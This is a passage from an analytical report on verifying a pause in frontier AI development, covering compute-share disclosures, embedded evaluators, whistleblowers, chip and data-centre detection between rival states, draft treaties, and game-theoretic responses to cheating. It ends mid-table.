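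A challenger might want to overtake the leader as well as catch up. Suppose the leader scores 170 on a capability index, a challenger scores 160, and the agreement forbids anyone to go above 170. The challenger can catch up but can't win customers by offering a better model than the leader's. Competition then shifts to prices, sales staff and existing contracts, where the leader probably has the advantage.

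Any permission could limit this danger by excluding agreements on prices or customers, by requiring companies to put the spare compute into safety research, and by expiring after a few months unless an outside body renewed it. But leaving challengers free to catch up makes the pause less attractive to the companies that have to join it. The leaders might not use an exemption that satisfied Ferguson, because they would lose too much of their lead.

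## Verification inside and between companies

Even with legal permission, a developer that paused would have to convince its rivals that it had. The simplest proof would be to let them inspect its code and data centres, but that would reveal its trade secrets. The main proposals of late 2026 would therefore have an outsider review the developer's records and tell its rivals only what they need to know.

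### Counting what the chips do

In November, Larsen and Dean set out a scheme for verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular reports on how a company divides its chips among different kinds of work. Each report takes five steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. The entry for a research job names its owner, its code and data, and any AI agent that started it. The entry for customer traffic gives the account, the model and the amount of text, and usually includes a transcript.
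2. The company converts chip-hours on different hardware into one unit, such as an hour on Nvidia's H100 chip.
3. AI classifiers and human staff sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and estimate how much compute stood idle.
4. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion rates, an estimate of its error rate and descriptions of about 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities research. It picks these projects at random, with bigger ones more likely to come up.
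5. An outside auditor checks the report.

In one example, a company cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute. The 66 per cent consists of 64 per cent for the research itself and 2 per cent for serving customers whose conversations the company later trains on. If the company left out the 2 per cent, it could improve its models on chips it reported as serving the public.

Whether a company passes can depend on the conversion rates between chips. Suppose it has 100 old chips and 100 new ones, and uses 20 of the new ones for capabilities research. If a new chip counts as two old ones, research takes 40/300 of the company's compute, or 13 per cent. If a new chip counts as four, the share is 80/500, or 16 per cent, which would break a 15 per cent cap. A company could honestly use either rate, since a new chip may be twice as fast at one task and four times as fast at another.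 Rivals would therefore have to agree on the rates in advance.

The random sample makes it risky to pass off capabilities research as something else. If 10 per cent of the compute in the sampled category is mislabelled, 30 draws have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. At 2 per cent, the chance is 45 per cent for a single report but 97 per cent over three months of reports. The auditor still has to recognise that the project is mislabelled. If the auditor does so only a third of the time, the chance of detecting the 10 per cent mislabelling in one report drops to 64 per cent.

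Larsen and Dean want companies to publish these reports where false ones would be penalised. They would start with the safety policy that California's Senate Bill 53 already requires, and move to financial statements as soon as possible. A chief executive who is liable for the figures has a good reason to check them, which could also catch staff who cheat without telling their managers. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor the compute figures it publishes about itself.

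### Wrong labels and hidden chips

Lifland sees two ways to defeat the system. A company can deceive the auditor about the known chips, or do the forbidden work on chips that the auditor doesn't know about. He argues that almost any restriction short of switching the chips off needs this kind of check. Even a waiting period does, because a company could run its newest model on hidden chips.

A company can mislabel work without lying. An experiment that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably may make the model both safer and more useful, and a manager close to the cap will tend to call the experiment safety research. If the company had to publish the results, as Lifland and colleagues suggested in August, it would gain much less from the safety label.

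A company could hide compute more easily in customer traffic than in safety research. In the example with a cap, 51 per cent of compute serves customers and 11 per cent goes to safety and other research. Hiding another 6 per cent would take more than half of the research category but less than an eighth of the customer traffic. The auditor also can't read all of that traffic, because some customers' contracts forbid the developer to keep transcripts.

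Cryptography may help here. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a company commits to a particular model and then proves that each answer came from that model. An auditor could use such proofs to confirm that the chips in the customer column ran the declared model, or that researchers under a waiting period used an old one. The proofs don't show who asked for an answer or what the other chips were doing. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed this and other methods in May, including attaching sensors to hardware and recomputation, in which an auditor reruns part of a job to see whether it gives the recorded result.

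A developer that hides chips must also hide what it spends on them. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion, less than a third of which went on serving customers. To hide 6 per cent of that bill, Anthropic would have had to conceal more than $500 million of spending in six months from its accountants. It would be easier to have a friendly outside company do the research on its own chips and send back the results. Larsen and Dean recommend that each report explicitly deny any such arrangement. A developer that had one would then have to make a false statement to conceal it.

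### What a 6 per cent error would allow

Larsen and Dean concede that the basic version of their scheme cannot reliably verify a slowdown that companies are trying to evade. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under heavy pressure. This figure is their estimate of how a stronger design would perform against the attacks they foresee. It also depends on closing both gaps, because even perfect labels for the visible chips would not limit what companies do on hidden ones.

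If the error is 6 percentage points of total compute, a company that reports using 15 per cent for capabilities research may be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more than a 15 per cent cap allows. (If the error is 6 per cent of the reported figure, the true share is at most about 16 per cent.) Under the formula Tadepalli uses for software progress, and with the same number of researchers, a company using 21 per cent would progress at 60 per cent of its original speed and an honest rival at 51 per cent. After six months, the cheating company would be ahead by about half a month of full-speed progress, compared with about three months for a company that ignored the cap. An audit this accurate would therefore remove most of the gain from cheating, and the result is similar if AI does all the research labour.

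Deciding when to accuse a company is harder. If measurements can be off by six percentage points in either direction, an honest company at 15 per cent and a cheating company at 27 per cent could both get a reading of 21 per cent. Rivals who never want to punish an honest company would have to tolerate both. They could instead aim for 9 per cent and treat any reading above 15 per cent as a violation, but then everyone would give up more research to make up for poor measurement. Averaging several reports would reduce accidental errors, but not deliberate bias by a company.

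### Evaluators inside the company

Compute shares reveal little about whether a company is keeping its other promises, such as monitoring its AI agents, but embedded evaluators could check those. Amodei wants them to verify that a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its training methods produce models that do what people intend. He calls embedding evaluators the key step for making any promise about pacing verifiable.

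On 18 September, six days after his essay, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) said that both firms expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that no standards yet existed for what evaluators may see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the biggest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, though it says pooled or government money would be better.

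A team from METR followed on 15 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand and decides whether a passage falls into one. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

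Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its criteria for evaluators and says they should hold no equity in the company they examine. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it also makes money by helping other businesses adopt AI. Anthropic is working with a third evaluator, SecureBio, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, the target of the July break-in.

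METR soon used its access to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It is useful for an outsider to report this, but a joint pause triggered by the review would have started sixteen weeks late.

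Google, Meta and OpenAI also joined Anthropic in giving METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. OpenAI's promise of embedded evaluators and the White House accord came later, in September. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes that people still question the science and independence of AI evaluation. Money is part of the problem at OpenAI too. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI output that METR used to investigate the break-in. Stan also reports that Californian lawmakers had passed a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028.

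### Supervisors without penalties

Both Amodei and Anthropic compare the evaluators to bank supervisors, who work inside the banks they oversee. The access is similar, but the powers are very different:

| | Bank examiner in the United States | Evaluator at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the examiner | A government agency | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The agency, in some cases from compulsory fees on banks | Anthropic, in Accenture's case |
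| Who sees the findings | The agency and the bank, in confidence | The public, in METR's case, after any redactions |
| What can follow a violation | Orders, fines, removal of managers | Bad publicity |
| Who can end the arrangement | The government | Anthropic |

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties stand behind them. He thinks Amodei's evaluators would be much more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen even more for consulting than for auditing. (Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm, but had broken away before the collapse.)

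Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that METR has too few staff and only has authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had dated or lived with someone at a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

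Bank supervision gives Karpf's objection more support than he claims. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The supervisors had access to the bank, knew about its problems and had legal powers over it, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not done enough to make the bank fix those problems in time.

The best reply to Karpf is that in a pause among rivals, the rivals can impose the penalty themselves. If the others have promised to pause only while company A does, a credible report that A is cheating frees them to resume development, and A loses the benefit of their pause. The evaluator then needs to be quick and believable, but not powerful. Rivals can also agree to treat expelling an evaluator as cheating, so that A gains nothing by revoking access. This answers Karpf only if the companies want the pause to last.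 If they would all rather race, none of them will punish cheating, and the public will have no protection.

Evaluators have some influence even without penalties. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, whose own evidence it judged inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a no. METR published its criticism and said it expected the company to revise the report, though revising a report is much easier for a company than stopping a training run.

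The comparison with Andersen is also weaker if outsiders can check the evaluator's work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the break-in, also thinks it is premature to talk of auditing, because most of what companies say about safety is too vague to confirm or refute. That objection applies less to a share of compute, which is a definite number.

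### Employees as informal checks

An employee may expose cheating before an auditor does. Lifland and colleagues suggest that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify a company's use of compute if the government threatened harsh penalties. They would still prefer auditors with extensive access.

A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. Suppose 50 employees know about a hidden project, and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in any month. The chance that at least one does is 64 per cent in the first month and 95 per cent within three. With only ten employees, it is 18 per cent in the first month and 45 per cent within three. AI agents can do work that once took dozens of people, which makes such small teams more practical. Many employees also own shares in the company, so they would lose money by exposing the project.

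An employee who reports that their company broke a promise to its rivals has less legal protection than one who reports a crime. Companies could strengthen that protection by putting the terms of a pause into the safety policies that California's Senate Bill 53 requires them to follow. Breaking the terms would then also break the law, and California protects employees who report violations of the law to the authorities, though not those who report them to a competitor.

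Employees who move to a rival can reveal that their former company is breaking the pause, even if they don't mean to expose it. California doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements, so researchers there move easily between companies. But detection this way is slow. If 200 people know about a project, 15 per cent of them leave each year and a third of those go to rivals, a rival hires one about every five weeks. These recruits are still bound by confidentiality agreements, and a rival that wants an excuse to end its own pause may exaggerate what they have said. Their tips are most useful as a reason for an auditor to investigate.

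### What rivals need to see

The public wants to know how dangerous the models are and whether a company handles them responsibly, so it needs test results, accounts of incidents and the reasoning behind the conclusions. A rival deciding whether to keep pausing needs a few exact facts, but not the other company's research findings. It has to know how much compute that company controls, what share goes to capabilities research, how wrong that figure could be, and how soon it would hear of a change.

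METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which had many redactions, was more useful to the public than it would have been to a rival. METR was allowed to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are. A rival would also want to know whether a gap concealed a training run.

A mutual auditor would give rivals less to worry about. Five developers could each nominate one examiner, and the team of five could inspect them all. Each developer would face four examiners chosen by its rivals. Examiners might leak secrets to the companies that nominated them, so the developers should nominate outsiders and agree not to hire them for some years afterwards. The team would keep the evidence to itself and publish one line about each company, giving its share of compute, the margin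 of error and whether the team was able to enter every site. Cotra notes that competitors already learn about one another mainly from public reports.

Reports every two weeks are a rather slow way to detect cheating. A company that starts cheating on the first day of a reporting period has two weeks before the report is due, plus however long the audit takes. The examiners could also post a short, signed daily notice confirming that they still have full access. If a company locked them out, the notice would not appear, and its rivals would know by the next morning.

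## Verification between rival states

An American company that secretly broke a pause would have to hide it from its accountants, its staff and perhaps the police. But if the US government wanted the company to cheat, the police would help. The same is true of a Chinese company and its government. Neither government would accept the other's courts or auditors, and each would suspect monitoring software written by the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) therefore plans for governments that spend billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on defeating the checks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin School, also makes pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics.

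Inspectors would need to know whether declared chips are being used only as their owner says, and whether any chips are undeclared. Iraq's nuclear program shows why checking only what is declared is not enough. During the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported none missing, while Iraq was trying to enrich uranium at undeclared sites. Outsiders learned how far that work had progressed only after the 1991 Gulf War. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's methods for what it could offer for AI.

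### Counting chips and finding data centres

Chips are easier to count at the factory than after they have been sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The research group Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think more tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

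Production records would not be equally useful to the United States and China. Most of the companies that keep them are in the United States or allied countries, so China would have to trust those companies about how many chips Americans have. The United States would need records from China's own chip factories, which it has no way to audit.

A state can use satellites to look for a rival's data centres without the rival's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, or the equivalent, draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for a building of only 2,000 square metres. An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten describe found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level. Smaller sites are harder to identify because the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips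 fit in a 12-metre container.

Electricity meters can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that even 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. Parshall also cites evidence that a data centre's power use follows different patterns when it is training models and when it is serving customers, so a meter might distinguish the two where a photograph can't. But the method depends on trustworthy readings from the national grid and misses sites that generate their own power. It therefore suits a government policing its own companies much better than one checking on a rival.

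### Watching what the chips do

States can check a known site without new technology by sending inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", with Chinese inspectors inside American AI companies and American inspectors inside Chinese ones. They could question staff and read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. This would expose nearly all of the companies' trade secrets to the inspectors.

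The article replies that governments can steal those secrets anyway. That is partly true, but inspectors with full access would learn more, and sooner, and their government could use what they learned if the pause collapsed. The article also compares the scheme to American and Russian inspections of warheads at each other's bases. Those inspectors counted objects under covers and learned almost nothing about how to build a warhead, whereas an AI company's work logs are largely a record of how to build the next model.

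Machines might do the checking without showing anybody the secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, describe six largely independent layers of verification for work that uses thousands of chips for months:

- security features built into the chips, which keep traces of what they did;
- taps on the network, which intercept the data passing between chips;
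- sensors that measure physical signs of work, such as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- each government's own intelligence services.

Both sides would vet the taps and sensors, and their data would go to secure computers that compare it with the company's declaration. Features built into the chips could give the most precise picture, but China would have to trust chips that American companies designed. Taps and sensors partly avoid this problem because engineers could add them to existing chips. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, also sees promise in tools that would not expose states' or companies' secrets. In 2025, however, Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around the technical layers until much more research was done, and in August 2026 AI Frontiers still acknowledged that the near-term tools were not robust.

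Rival states can also use recomputation, which means rerunning a random sample of the work a company has declared. If 1 per cent of a long record is false, 300 samples have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false piece. Both sides have to trust the computers that do the rerunning, because those computers need the company's models, data and code. Rerunning can't reveal work that a company left out of the record, so sensors would have to confirm that the declared jobs account for all the electricity used.

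Network limits make forbidden training harder. Chips that train one model together usually exchange updates constantly, while chips that serve customers need far less contact with distant groups. Slow links between groups should therefore obstruct a large training run but still allow serving. With newer training methods, however, each group can work on its own copy of the model and exchange updates only occasionally. In Parshall's calculations, a limit of 25 gigabits per second does little to hinder a cheat except at the smallest sites. Slow links would probably also allow much reinforcement learning, since a large part of it consists of running a model on practice tasks.

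The speeds in this table are rough judgements, because nobody has tried most of these methods on AI across a hostile border.

| Method | What it detects | Likely speed | What the rival learns | Available in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Chips missing from declared sites | Months | How many chips a country has | Company records exist, but no joint register |
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | Weeks to months, often during construction | Little that it could not see already | Yes |
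| Power monitoring | Smaller sites with heavy, steady use | Days to months | Details of the electricity grid | Meters exist, but rivals do not share readings |
| On-site inspection | Forbidden work at known sites | Days, if inspectors stay there | Almost everything | Yes, but no agreement permits it |
| Sealed or jointly built devices | Work that differs from the declaration | Hours to days | Only a pass or a fail, if they work | No |
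| Network limits | Nothing, but they hinder some training | Immediate | How the data centre is wired | Partly |
| Sampled re-running | False records | Days | Little, if the computers are secure | The method exists, but not the trusted computers |
| Interviews and intelligence | Anything that people know | Unpredictable | Whatever staff or spies give away | Yes |

Intelligence is the only method in the table that could find a hidden site, a false record or a secret research team, but it is also the least dependable. A Chinese engineer who tells Americans about a hidden cluster risks a charge of espionage, not just dismissal. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up but say their effect is unclear.

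### How large a hidden cluster could be

If a state deliberately conceals a cluster, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Parshall assumes that an H100 in a long training run works at 40 per cent of its top speed, which comes to about 6.8 × 10¹⁹ calculations a day. At that rate, hidden clusters would need these times to finish a training run:

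| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁷ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 months | 40 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 15 days | 4 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 1.5 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 3.5 hours | 15 days | 5 months |

A computing cluster near the smallest size that satellites can detect could finish a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in less than five months, if its owner knew how to carry it out. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer calculations than that.

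Learning how to build more capable AI takes research, which also needs chips. Suppose a Chinese developer normally uses a million H100-equivalents for research and is six months behind an American one. Both agree to stop, but the Chinese developer secretly continues with 100,000 chips. By the formula Tadepalli uses for software progress, the same researchers would progress at about 35 per cent of their normal speed, so the Chinese developer would need 17 months to catch up. If AI did all the research, the amount of labour would fall in proportion to the chips, and catching up would take five years. A hidden cluster of this size therefore threatens a two-year pause much more than a three-month one. It is also more dangerous if the rivals start level, because the developer that cheats would be two months ahead after half a year.

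The larger a cluster is, the harder it is to hide its electricity use. Parshall estimates that a cheat in the United States would need about 20,000 H100s, drawing 32 megawatts, to complete a run of 10²⁷ calculations in two years. Only about fifty American industrial sites, such as refineries and steel mills, use enough power that the extra load might go unnoticed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal a cluster hidden on the seabed.

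### Many small sites

A cheat could instead spread its chips over many buildings. Parshall works through a run of 10²⁶ calculations in which groups of 16 chips sit behind the electricity meters of businesses that use at least five times as much power. The cheat needs about 130 such sites, and the United States has about 235,000 that would do. If inspectors make n random visits, their chance of finding at least one group is

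1 − (1 − 130/235,000)ⁿ,

which reaches 95 per cent after about 5,400 visits. Over two years that is 2,700 a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 workplace inspections that the American safety regulator makes. A run a tenth of the size needs only 13 sites, and inspectors would then have to make about 24,000 visits a year. (These figures assume that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips.)

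A cheating state would not lower its chance of being caught by working faster. To finish in a quarter of the time, it would need four times as many sites, so inspectors making the same number of visits per year would be just as likely to catch it before it finished.

Inspecting thousands of randomly chosen factories is workable inside one country, but neither China nor the United States would let the other's inspectors do it on its territory. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At that rate, the chance of finding one of the 130 groups in two years is 2 per cent. Each government would have to inspect its own businesses and find a way to convince the other that it had really done so. Koopmanschap and Barten leave that problem out of their analysis.

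### Research that needs few chips

As AI methods improve, a state that cheats has fewer chips to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued during a pause, about 370 chips could do after three years what takes 10,000 today. Progress can also be sudden. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

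The paper therefore proposes restricting research as well as training. Governments would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. The paper argues that this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This argument has weakened since 2025 because AI agents allow secret teams to be smaller.

Secret research was hard to detect even before AI. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. Western governments understood the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

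### Two draft treaties

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Scholefield and colleagues' Conditional AI Safety Treaty would instead let development continue under supervision until auditors found the risk unacceptable.

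| | MIRI's draft | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| When development stops | As soon as the treaty applies | When auditors find the risks unacceptable |
| What it restricts | No training above 10²⁴ calculations; approval needed above 10²²; limits on some research | Training above a compute threshold needs close oversight |
| How it checks | Chip tracking, inspectors with physical access to chips, and each government's own intelligence | Audits of models, information security and company governance |
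| Who decides | An executive council, at first only the United States and China | An international network of government AI safety institutes |

MIRI's draft would limit training so strictly that no one could train DeepSeek-R1 again. That Chinese model, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. The draft would also forbid keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, together outside a monitored site. Inspectors would begin with continuous access to the chips, and once sealed devices were good enough, they would replace some of the visits.

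These measures are very intrusive, but they leave the central council fairly little to judge, because the limits are numbers fixed in advance. The council would still have to revise the limits and decide when to lift them, and with only two members, neither could outvote the other. Other countries would have to join or face pressure from the coalition. The paper predicts that without global enforcement, a third country would catch up with the two leaders, probably in a couple of years.

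The conditional treaty restricts less but needs a central authority with much more discretion. That authority has to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that tests can't yet certify a system as safe. They list such institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but not in China. The Chinese government would be very unlikely to let a network of these institutes order a Chinese company to stop.

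Both plans therefore require the two governments to accept an institution that does not exist. MIRI's draft has the advantage that parts of it could work without the council. It explicitly supports independent checking by the United States and China, and each could track chips and monitor data centres while still negotiating the rest. Scher and colleagues concede that the full treaty lacks political will, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

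### The incident hotline

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, with chip export controls kept out of the talks. Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended five days later. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both governments, except that the White House calls the technology "SI", for super intelligence, the name Trump prefers.

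*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. On 10 November, Bessent still described the hotline as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reports that the governments also intended to exchange good practice in testing advanced models.

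The announced terms do not define an incident or require anyone to report one. They also do not allow either side to inspect the other or restrict training. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union went further by requiring each to notify the other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A hotline is also useful only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

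A working communication channel could still help with a pause that starts with an accident. The Chinese government could quickly be told of an American accident, but it would have no way to check what it was told.

### Relying on one's own eyes

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in 1972 without a joint inspectorate or a court. Each side relied on what the treaties called "national technical means", mainly its own satellites and radars. They promised not to interfere with each other's surveillance or deliberately hide weapons from it. This worked fairly well for missile silos, which are large and slow to build. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the accompanying treaty on missile defences, though the Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989.

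On-site inspections came later and were limited at first. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Both teams checked what left the factories but did not tour the production lines. Inspections last only as long as both states consent. Those under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, but both countries could still monitor each other by satellite.

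A similar bargain over AI would need no central authority. Each government could declare every data centre above 10 megawatts and promise not to bury it or disguise its cooling. Inspectors at the gate could count the chips going in and out without seeing any code. These measures would make a large hidden cluster much riskier to build, but they would reveal less about how declared sites use their chips. Millions of chips would go on serving customers at those sites, and a company could divert 100,000 of them to research without any change visible to satellites.

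A shutdown is easier to check. Koopmanschap and Barten treat switching off the power as the reliable last resort when inspectors can't tell what chips are doing. Infrared satellites may be able to detect whether a large data centre has stopped giving off heat. But a shutdown also cuts off service to customers, and no frontier developer has offered to pause on those terms.

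## Responding to cheating and ending a pause

If an audit or a satellite image shows that one party has broken the pause, the others have to respond themselves, because no court will act. The threat of a response deters cheating only if a potential cheat expects the others to carry it out. They probably will only if responding leaves them better off than doing nothing.

### What the others can do

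The obvious response to cheating is to resume development in full. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a developer gets 0 if it keeps pausing while its rival races and 1 if it resumes, so the threat to resume is credible. The threat is least credible when the danger is greatest, because a developer may then do better to keep pausing even while its rival races, and a rival that knows this can cheat without expecting retaliation. Full resumption also hurts the developers that kept to the agreement. After a month or two, they might all prefer to forgive the cheater and start again, but a developer that expects to be forgiven has less reason not to cheat.

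Under a compute cap, the others can resume in part. If one company cheats by using 21 per cent of its compute for capabilities research instead of 15, the rest can go up to 21 per cent too. Doing so has little downside for them and preserves most of the slowdown, so they would probably do it. But the cheat keeps whatever lead it has already gained. To remove that lead, the others would have to stay at 21 per cent after the cheat returned to 15, for as long as the cheat had been at 21.

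AI companies could also refuse to sell to a cheat or buy from it. They already buy from one another. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from Google. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), a study of modern price-fixing cartels, mentions that Mitsubishi cut off supplies of thermal fax paper to companies that refused to sell it at the recommended prices. A supplier that stops selling loses income, so it may overlook a small breach. But if it also competes with the customer, it may be too quick to stop selling, and may make a false accusation to weaken a rival. If several AI companies agreed to boycott a cheat, they would also need legal permission.

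Publicising a breach takes little effort and helps any company that competes with the cheat for customers and staff, so outsiders will discount the accusation unless an independent examiner confirms it. Publicity also does more harm to a company that recruits researchers by promising to be careful than to one that never made such a promise.

A company that posts a deposit in advance has already handed over the money it would lose by cheating. Suppose six months of secret research is worth $6 billion to a company, and examiners have an 80 per cent chance of catching it. To deter cheating, the deposit must be at least 6/0.8 = $7.5 billion. That is less than Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026, so the biggest companies could perhaps afford it. But if the secret research also brings a 10 per cent chance of a decisive lead worth $500 billion, the deposit must be at least $70 billion.

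### Deposits without a trusted holder

If two rivals hold each other's deposits, cheating carries no penalty, because when A cheats, B keeps A's $7.5 billion and A keeps B's equal deposit. Medieval rulers exchanged hostages, often their own sons, instead of money. A son mattered greatly to his father but was of little use to anybody else, so keeping the other ruler's hostage didn't make up for losing his own. The nearest equivalent in money is a deposit that the holder can destroy or give to charity but cannot keep. Even then, B may hesitate to destroy A's deposit, because A can destroy B's in revenge.

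Software could hold the deposits so that no rival has to. Five developers could lock their money on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, under a rule that four of them must sign before anyone forfeits a deposit. The accused will never sign, so a single ally can block the penalty by also refusing. If three signatures are enough, three companies can make an innocent one forfeit its deposit. Sending forfeited deposits to charity would keep the three from taking the money, but they would still have weakened a rival.

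The software also cannot detect cheating inside a data centre, so somebody has to report it. The developers could make forfeiture the default. The software would return each deposit in twelve monthly parts, releasing each part only if the examiners signed that they had full access and found no breach. A company that locked the examiners out would lose money without anybody having to accuse it. The developers would not have to trust anyone to hold the money, but they would still need honest examiners, since examiners could demand bribes for their signatures.

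Governments would find deposits even harder. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, so China is unlikely to leave a large sum where the United States or its allies could seize it.

Even when a common fund exists, a powerful member can bargain to pay less into it. In 1926, French, German, Belgian and Luxembourg steelmakers formed a cartel with production quotas and a compensation fund. The German members soon announced that they were resigning. *Continental Steel Trust* (1927), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, says that they withdrew their resignations when the cartel revised the quotas so that Germany would pay less into the fund. In return, Germany promised to limit its exports to France.

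### Retaliating by mistake

The discussion so far has assumed that the other developers know for certain who cheated. If the evidence is ambiguous, they may retaliate against an innocent developer, which may retaliate in turn.

Under tit-for-tat, a simple rule for repeated games, a developer pauses in the first month and then does whatever its rival appeared to do the month before. Suppose developers A and B both follow the rule, and A once mistakes B's pause for cheating. A resumes for a month. B responds by resuming the next month, just as A returns to the pause, and they keep alternating. Each gets 5 one month and 0 the next, an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 they would get if both kept pausing. A second mistake may return both to the pause or make both race at once. If mistakes keep happening at random, however rarely, the two will in the long run spend a quarter of their time in each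 of the four combinations of pausing and racing, and average only 2.25.

Several variants are more forgiving:

| Rule | Response to an apparent breach | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
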